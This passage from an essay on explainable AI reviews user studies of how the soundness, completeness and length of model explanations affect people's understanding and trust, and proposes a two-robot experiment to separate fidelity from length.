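| High | Low | Understanding among the worst |
| Low | High | Second-best average understanding; the three lowest trust scores |

Kulesza and colleagues found that readers of the two most complete versions had the best understanding and were also the most positive about the benefits of the explanations relative to the effort. The researchers had expected the medium version to be the best compromise and the fullest one to overwhelm people. Soundness without completeness worked badly. People with the soundest explanations of the songs looked at the diagram of the whole process about half as often as people with the least sound ones, and expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail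 about twice as often.

With only four or five people in each group, one unusual participant could change these results. No group saw explanations low in both soundness and completeness, as many short commercial explanations are. The soundest explanation of a song was also longer than the one-test tree, so soundness and length changed together.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports much larger experiments, with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model using either two features or eight. Some could see how the model calculated its predictions, while others saw only the results. The two-feature model, for example, added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. All the versions gave the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so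 differences between the groups came from what people saw of the model.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature calculation were best at working out what the model would predict. People who saw the eight-feature calculation were worst, even compared with those who saw no calculation. A complete and perfectly accurate explanation can therefore leave people less able to predict a model than no explanation. The researchers had not planned to compare the eight-feature and no-calculation groups, but they found the same result in their second experiment, which repeated the first with lower prices.

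Seeing the calculation also made it harder to catch a mistake. One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it gave so much weight to bathrooms. People who could see the calculation stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who could not. The effect disappeared in a third experiment, where people made their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in a fourth experiment, except among people who got a warning that the apartment was unusual.

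Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the model's details probably overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment. They inferred this from the results and did not measure workload, but something similar happened in the strategy game, where people who saw reward bars mentioned the state of the game less often. A supervisor studying a robot's rules might likewise miss an impossible reading from its battery sensor.

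These experiments used one simple equation and one type of decision, and nobody had to follow a sequence of actions. None of the short explanations were partly wrong, so the experiments can't show how much accuracy a reader should give up for brevity.

### Trust that rises for the wrong reasons

In the coffee experiment, people who were given explanations also reported significantly more trust. They had just watched the agent go wrong four times, so it is unclear whether more trust was appropriate. It would make more sense for them to trust the explanations, which had helped them find the causes of those failures.

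Kulesza and colleagues asked people separately whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included everything important. The two answers differed by only 1.5 points on average on a 21-point scale. People who had the least sound but very complete explanations rated them slightly higher for accuracy than for completeness. Readers may sense that something is wrong with an explanation without knowing what, so their trust is a poor substitute for measuring fidelity.

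People's stated trust can also differ from their behavior. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-feature calculation were more confident in the model than people who saw only the results of the eight-feature model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, even though doing so would have made their estimates of ordinary apartments more accurate. The difference in confidence was no longer significant in the second experiment. The choice between Pac-Man agents is a better measure of trust, because it shows whether people choose the more trustworthy agent.

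Professional experience does not solve the problem, as Kaur, Nori and colleagues found in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), another study outside reinforcement learning. They gave 11 data scientists a model, a tool for explaining it and a dataset with planted faults. Four noticed that the researchers had set some people's ages to the average, and one noticed that three categories of government worker were the same. In a survey of 197 data scientists, respondents leaned toward deploying a model even when the explanations were nonsensical, although more experienced respondents did so less.

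### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies the fidelity and length of an agent's explanation separately. In the strategy game and the coffee task, the groups differed in what they saw, but no group got a deliberately simplified and partly wrong account of the agent. The Pac-Man study changed the content of the scenes but not their number. The apartment experiments changed the amount of information while keeping it accurate, and the music study changed accuracy and length together.

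Length and fidelity are hard to separate because describing a policy's exceptions takes space. The delivery robot's ordered list is both short and exact, but it also differs from the short rules in format, which could cause any effect found in a comparison.

One solution is to use two robots. The first is the original, which moves in state 7. The second does the same in every other state but recharges in state 7. Both sets of rules from the worked example can then serve as an explanation of either robot:

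| Explanation | Agreement with the first robot | Agreement with the second robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short rules (5 conditions) | 87.5% | 100% |
| Exact rules (10 conditions) | 100% | 87.5% |

Each person would see one explanation of one robot. Comparing the rows gives the effect of length, and comparing the two groups with 100% agreement to the two with 87.5% gives the effect of fidelity. Every text appears once as an accurate explanation and once as an inaccurate one, so differences in wording can't cause the fidelity effect.

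For each robot, the experiment would also need a group that gets no explanation, because most people would probably guess that a robot with a low battery recharges. In state 7, that guess is right for the second robot and wrong for the first.

The researchers should report predictions for state 7 separately, because the explanations conflict only there. They could measure effort by response time and by a rating after each episode. To measure trust, they could let participants stop the robot and count how often participants do so when they should and how often they do so for no reason. In the two groups with an inaccurate explanation, they could also record whether participants notice when the robot breaks the rules participants were given.

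The four main groups would need about 130 people in total, roughly as many as in the strategy game experiment, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation. Detecting an effect half that size would take about 500 people. These totals don't include the two groups without an explanation.

Eight states are too few for a realistic test, since people could soon memorise them. The same design works for larger hand-written controllers, as long as the two controllers differ in only a few situations. With trained networks, neither explanation is likely to be exact, so researchers would first have to measure all four agreement rates. They should also vary how often the exceptional situation occurs, and have people use the same explanation long enough to learn it.
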